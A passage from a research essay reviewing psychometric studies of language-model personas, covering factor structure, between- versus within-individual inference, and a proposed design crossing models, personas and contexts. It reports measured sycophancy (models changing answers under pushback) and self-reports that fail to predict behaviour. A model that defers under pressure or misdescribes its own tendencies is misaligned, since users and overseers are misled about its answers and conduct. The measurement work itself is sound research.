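| Llama 2-Chat 70B | yes | 0.82 | 0.39 |
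| GPT-4o | yes | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Large instruction-tuned models did well, and models without instruction tuning failed. Flan-PaLM 540B also passed the check on other questionnaires. Its conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and at 0.73 with valuing conformity. But a trait passed this check if its correlations "matched or exceeded" the human ones, so a model could not fail for exaggerating correlations, which other researchers consider a fault.

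The untuned models failed. PaLM 62B and Flan-PaLM 62B are the same size, and the main difference is that Flan-PaLM has learned to follow instructions such as "respond in a way that matches this description". Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that the abilities behind instruction following and language understanding also help models emulate personality. That explanation is sensible, but it suggests that the test scores measure role-play.

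Agreement between questionnaires might not extend to behavior, so the researchers also had four models write social media posts. The prompts used adjectives such as "extremely talkative" to set the level of one trait. A separate program rated the personality expressed in the posts, and its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

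The adjectives alone could produce most of that 0.67. The prompted level correlated with the ratings of the posts at about 0.77, averaged over models and traits, and with the questionnaire scores at 0.80 or more for nearly all models. If the prompted level were the only link between scores and posts, they would correlate at roughly 0.77 × 0.80 = 0.62. This estimate is rough because these are rank correlations that cover only the prompts targeting a given trait. Still, a person told to act extremely talkative would look just as consistent across a questionnaire and a post.

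Serapio-García and colleagues' claims vary somewhat within the paper. They call the traits "synthetic" throughout and describe them as traits that people may perceive in a model's output. They also propose using the tests to predict toxic behavior before a model's release. The abstract of their 2025 journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, refers both to traits embedded in models and to a style that can mimic human traits. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) presents the method as the first scientifically validated personality test for chatbots. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says more cautiously that the method can test how well an evaluation predicts real-world behavior.

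The evidence for mimicry is strong, but the 1,250 prompts do not test whether we can predict how a model will behave without one of these personas.

### Disagreement over the factor structure

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, dispute that correlations across personas match those across people. They gave a 60-item revision of the Big Five Inventory to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, each answering as 100 personas. In human answers, the items form five clean groups, but none of the models reproduced these groups, whether the items came in separate calls or in one conversation.

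The problem did not show up in Cronbach's alpha, which averaged at least 0.70 across the five traits for every model, with a high of 0.94 for Llama 2. Alpha will be high for all five scales even if the items of all five rise and fall together. A model that sorts personas only from pleasant to unpleasant could therefore have high alphas on all five scales even though they all measure the same trait.

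Sühr and colleagues also found that models tend to agree with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. The researchers gave the models a 50-item test without personas and reversed the scores of items worded in the opposite direction. On a five-point scale, the average difference between the two kinds of item was close to zero for over a million people, 0.6 points for GPT-4, and 1.5 points for the other two models. If an extraversion score depends this much on the direction of the wording, it can hardly predict behavior outside the questionnaire.

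The full five-factor model also fit poorly in confirmatory factor analysis. Its CFI was between 0.24 and 0.58 for the three language models, far below the usual threshold of 0.95.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, consider this test too strict for simulated people. Human data often fail it too, especially when researchers compare countries, so a model could improve a great deal and still fail. They prefer measures that show gradual progress, such as whether traits change with age in a virtual population as they do in people. They found that more detailed and realistic personas improved results on these measures.

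Sühr and colleagues' figures partly support this objection. Human answers to another Big Five questionnaire reached a CFI of only 0.71 for the full model. For one trait at a time, GPT-4's answers fit about as well as people's did (0.78 and 0.79). But the models' answers lacked the groups of items found in people's answers, and that difference does not depend on a threshold. The results are noisy, with only 100 personas per model, but noise seems unlikely to hide a structure as clear as the human one.

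Bai and colleagues offer the looser standard only for judging how well models simulate people, and they state that their research is not about the models' intrinsic personality. If we accept their criticism, a model may be a better simulator than Sühr and colleagues suggest, but we still learn nothing about the model's own tendencies.

A model may have stable tendencies even if its personas' answers do not reproduce the expected factor structure. For example, it might give in to pushback in every conversation, while its personas' answers fail to separate agreeableness from conscientiousness.

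### Between people and within one individual

Even a perfect match between the correlations might not reveal the model's own dispositions. In 2003 the psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that a trait model which fits the differences between people need not describe what happens inside any of them. Five factors may summarize how a population varies without each person having five corresponding mechanisms. Peter Molenaar made a related argument in 2004 using the mathematics of random processes. The structure of differences between people equals the structure of one person's variation over time only under strict conditions. Everyone must follow the same statistical model, and its properties must not change over time.

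A small invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Three typists each type three pages at different speeds.

| Typist | Words per minute | Errors per page |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30, 40, 50 | 9, 10, 11 |
| Ben | 50, 60, 70 | 6, 7, 8 |
| Cleo | 70, 80, 90 | 3, 4, 5 |

The three typists average 40, 60 and 80 words per minute, with 10, 7 and 4 errors, so the correlation between typists is −1. Faster typists make fewer errors because they are more skilled. Within each typist the correlation is +1, because anyone who hurries makes more mistakes. Across all nine pages the correlation is −0.71, but it would be a mistake to advise Ana to type faster because of that figure, since she would make more errors.

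People's behavior appears to vary a lot from one occasion to the next. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) built psychological profiles from three posts that each of 1,667 Reddit users made in different communities. Differences between posts by the same user accounted for 72% to 74% of the variance. This probably overestimates real change, because GPT-4o rated the profiles, the calculation counts measurement error as change, and two ways of scoring the same characteristic correlated at only 0.06 on average.

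If we treat the model behind a simulated sample as one individual, the sample is 1,250 observations of that individual, each under a different instruction. A correlation across personas is then a correlation within one individual, whereas the human correlation used to validate it is between individuals. The direct counterpart of the human correlation would need many models, each contributing one row of data.

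The variation in a simulated sample also comes from the prompt. When Sühr and colleagues removed the personas, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to most items every time, even at a temperature of 1, leaving too little variance for a factor analysis. An actor who convincingly played 1,250 characters would pass all of Serapio-García and colleagues' checks, but we would not take the results as a measure of how agreeable the actor is. Models can also predict many of these correlations from the wording of the items, so a model could pass without playing the characters very convincingly.

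One could object that a model has no self behind its roles, and that the helpful assistant most users meet is one more character. If so, correlations across personas might describe how the model changes when something in a conversation pushes it away from its default. For example, a prompt that made the model less agreeable might also make it more aggressive. This hypothesis about the model is reasonable, but it needs to be tested on behavior, and the correlations would still not show how agreeable or aggressive the model is by default.

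### Stated intentions and behavior

Such a test should compare a model's self-reports with its behavior. Han and colleagues (2025) did this and reported a "personality illusion", in which models answered personality questionnaires coherently but their answers failed to predict their choices in behavioral tasks. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) then asked whether the earlier tests had been unfair, since broad traits also predict specific acts weakly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

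They therefore added questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which psychologists use to predict a specific act from a person's attitude toward it, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and their intention. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47. One of these questions might be whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a certain card game, whereas a Big Five question would be whether it is cautious.

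Eleven models answered these questions and completed four tasks:

- In a card game, they chose how many cards to turn over, at the risk of hitting a penalty.
- To measure sycophancy, the researchers had them answer a moral dilemma, showed them a conflicting opinion and asked again. The score was how often they changed their answer.
- To measure honesty, they had them answer factual questions, state their confidence and then review it.
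- For implicit bias, they used a text version of a test that measures how readily people link groups with stereotypes.

The researchers gave the questionnaire and the task either in one conversation or in separate sessions. They also varied what made the runs differ. In one condition, they changed the temperature, random seed and system prompt but not the persona. In the other, the models answered as 30 characters from PersonaHub, a large collection of generated descriptions.

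The table shows how well the stated intention, or for honesty the stated attitude, predicted behavior, averaged over the models.

| Task | Shared session, no personas | Separate sessions, no personas | Separate sessions, personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | no clear change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

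The models' stated intentions matched their sycophancy as well as people's do when both were measured in the same session, but not when they were measured in separate sessions. The models' self-descriptions still correlated at 0.59 between the two settings, while their behavior did not correlate (−0.02). Apparently the questionnaire had changed the behavior. Asking a model whether it intends to defer to others can work like an instruction, as long as the question and answer remain in the context.

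Adding personas improved the agreement of self-reports between sessions in 75% of the combinations of model and task, and raised the correlation by 0.14 on average, but it hardly strengthened the link between self-reports and behavior. That link rose to 0.09 for sycophancy (95% interval −0.01 to 0.18) and fell for honesty. Nine models had no positive link in separate sessions without personas, and none of them gained a reliable one with personas.

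These results weaken the inference from persona correlations. The characters' self-descriptions became more stable, which would look like better reliability in a questionnaire study, but their link to behavior stayed weak.

### The exceptions

For honesty, much of the link between expressed attitude and behavior remained. Models that expressed a more favorable attitude to well-calibrated confidence in one run also tended to adjust their confidence better in a separate run. Kocielnik and colleagues call this their clearest candidate for a real connection, but only provisionally, because one of their robustness checks did not suit the task.

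Only two of the eleven models stayed coherent across all the tasks combined. The correlation for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.75 in shared sessions and 0.65 in separate ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Personas lowered the separate-session correlations to about 0.40 and 0.51, respectively. Nobody has explained why these two models differ from the rest. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

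The result for implicit bias is stable but has the opposite sign. Models that more strongly endorsed sorting without bias produced more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. They suggest that safety training changed what models report more than it changed their associations, since the pattern was strongest in the Claude models.

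The scoring method may explain the correlation more simply. Each model answered questions about two opposite policies, here unbiased sorting and quick, intuitive sorting, and the researchers reversed the sign of the behavior score to suit the policy. Suppose a model always rates unbiased sorting at 6 and intuitive sorting at 3, and always shows a bias of 0.5. Its behavior score is then −0.5 for unbiased sorting and +0.5 for intuitive sorting, so the correlation between ratings and behavior scores is −1 even though nothing has varied between personas or runs. This could also explain why the bias scores agreed almost perfectly between sessions (0.98).

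Kocielnik and colleagues checked the difference between a model's answers on the two policies, which guards against a separate problem, a general habit of agreeing. If the simpler explanation is right, the models still have a fixed gap between what they endorse and how they sort. That gap is interesting evidence about them, but it would come from their average answers rather than from how answers vary across personas. Each persona correlation also uses 60 observations (30 personas times two policies), so it is not purely across personas.

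Personas can affect behavior despite the weak link between intentions and behavior. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that adding a personality prompt changes models' results on tests of capability and safety. The prompts in Serapio-García and colleagues' study also clearly changed the posts. But a persona can change both questionnaire answers and task behavior without changing them in matching ways, and writing in character may be easier to match to a self-description than choosing cards or resisting pressure.

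### What persona data reveal about a model

A simple equation helps to separate the properties of a model that influence a simulated sample. For one model, write persona p's answer to question i as

answer = sᵢ + Σ wᵢₖaₖₚ + noise

where aₖₚ is the persona's value on attribute k (say, its age or how talkative it is), wᵢₖ is the weight the model gives that attribute on question i, and sᵢ is a shift that applies to every persona. If the attributes are unrelated to one another and the answers come from separate calls, the covariance of questions i and j across personas is

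Σ wᵢₖwⱼₖVar(aₖ)

The constant shift is the part of the equation that most resembles a disposition, but it does not affect the correlations. A model that added a full point to every character's agreeableness would have exactly the same correlations as one that added nothing, provided the answers stay within the scale.

The remaining covariance reflects how the model associates traits with one another. Answers to two questions correlate when the same persona attributes influence both. Choi and colleagues found that believing and sharing false claims overlapped almost completely. This overlap reflects those associations and does not show whether the model itself would share a claim that it rates as true.

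The individual weights are the cue weights that Suchecki and Florès measured, such as the heavy reliance on personal values. They are stable features of a model and useful to know, but they describe how the model infers what other people are like rather than its own dispositions.

Skill at role-play is the extent to which a model's answers follow the persona. Serapio-García and colleagues measured it by changing the prompted level of a trait from lowest to highest. The median score of Flan-PaLM 540B moved by 3.67 of the 4 possible points, and that of Mistral 7B Instruct by only 0.78. This difference reflects the smaller model's weaker control over the characters it plays, rather than a weaker personality of its own.

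A researcher can find out how much a persona's score depends on the model by giving the same personas to several models. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2025) comes close to doing this. GPT-4 wrote 310 biographies, with occupations in roughly the proportions of the census for England and Wales, then rated every character on about 1,700 adjectives and explained each rating.

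The study repeated the research behind HEXACO, a model of personality that adds honesty-humility to five other traits. In the most reliable solution, the adjectives formed ten factors rather than the six found in humans, with emotionality split into separate factors for gendered traits, sentimentality and anxiety.

Four models then answered a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire as the same characters. The table shows how strongly each model's questionnaire scores correlated with the scores from GPT-4's adjective ratings. It leaves out the signs because several adjective factors run opposite to the questionnaire scales, for example from honest to dishonest.

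| Trait | GPT-4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Phi-4 | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Emotionality | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Extraversion | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Openness | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Claude's questionnaire scores predict GPT-4's adjective ratings almost as well as GPT-4's own scores do, with an average correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.77. The scores must mostly reflect the biographies and what both models infer from them, so the agreement between GPT-4's two measures doesn't prove that GPT-4 has a stable personality. Phi-4 is weaker evidence because, as Mercer and colleagues point out, its training drew on GPT-4. Llama 3.2 is a very small model, and its low correlations probably reflect poor role-play, though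 it could also read the biographies differently.

Correlations cannot show whether one of the models made every character more honest than the others did, which is the kind of difference the European comparison found between models. The adjective ratings hint at such a uniform effect. All 310 characters gave the same rating on each of seven adjectives, including "homicidal", "murderous" and "sadistic". Mercer and colleagues suspect that safety training caused this. They had to drop these adjectives for lack of variance, so the analysis left out the answers most likely to reflect a fixed tendency of GPT-4.

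But they may equally have been correct answers about harmless characters. In another population, with mostly professional jobs and mild faults such as poor time management, 44 adjectives had no variance, including "dishonest" and "violent". Most of these regained some variance in the population with a wider range of jobs and more serious faults. Distinguishing a tendency of the model from correct answers about harmless characters would require some personas who are clearly not harmless, such as murderers.

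### Crossing models, personas and contexts

A better design would vary the model, the persona and the context independently, so that every model plays every persona in every situation. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, supply part of the idea. They divide a person's behavior into a stable part, a response to the situation that everyone shares, and a response specific to that person in that situation. They use the division to criticize fixed personas, which in their tests behaved almost the same in every situation, far more so than real people. Adding the model as a further factor turns it into a way of looking for dispositions:

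score = average + model + persona + context + combinations of these + noise

Each part has its own interpretation.

| Part | What a large value would mean |
|---|---|
| Model | One model scores higher than others whichever character it plays and whatever the situation |
| Persona | Models agree on what a character is like |
| Context | The situation affects every model and character alike |
| Model and persona combined | A model reads certain descriptions in its own way |
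| Model and context combined | A model has a tendency that appears only in certain situations |
| Persona and context combined | Characters respond differently to the same situation |

Suppose model A changes its answer under pressure in 30% of cases when playing an independent character and in 70% when playing a deferential one. For model B, the figures are 50% and 90%. The persona changes the rate by 40 points in both models, so a correlation across personas would look identical in A and B. But B is 20 points more sycophantic than A in either role. If that difference held across many characters and situations, it would be good evidence of a disposition.

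The design also needs runs without any persona, since a tendency that appears only in role-play may be a habit of portraying people in a certain way. The questionnaire and the behavior need to be in separate sessions, because otherwise the answers can steer the behavior, as they did for sycophancy. Each combination needs several runs to distinguish the combined effects from noise.

A researcher could then calculate the correlation that the original inference needed by correlating the model part of the questionnaire score with the model part of the behavior across models. Kocielnik and colleagues report that differences between models in self-reports do correspond to differences in behavior, and they suggest using self-reports to choose between models. That use is more promising than predicting behavior from personas, but it needs far more models than anyone has tested. With 11 models, an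 observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 0.85. With 50 models, the interval would still run from 0.26 to 0.68, and models that share training data or a developer provide less information than independent ones.

Correlations are unnecessary for checking a single model's self-reports against its behavior. If the model's self-reported rate of changing correct answers under pressure is one in ten without a persona, a researcher can apply pressure in a hundred new conversations and count how often it changes a correct answer.
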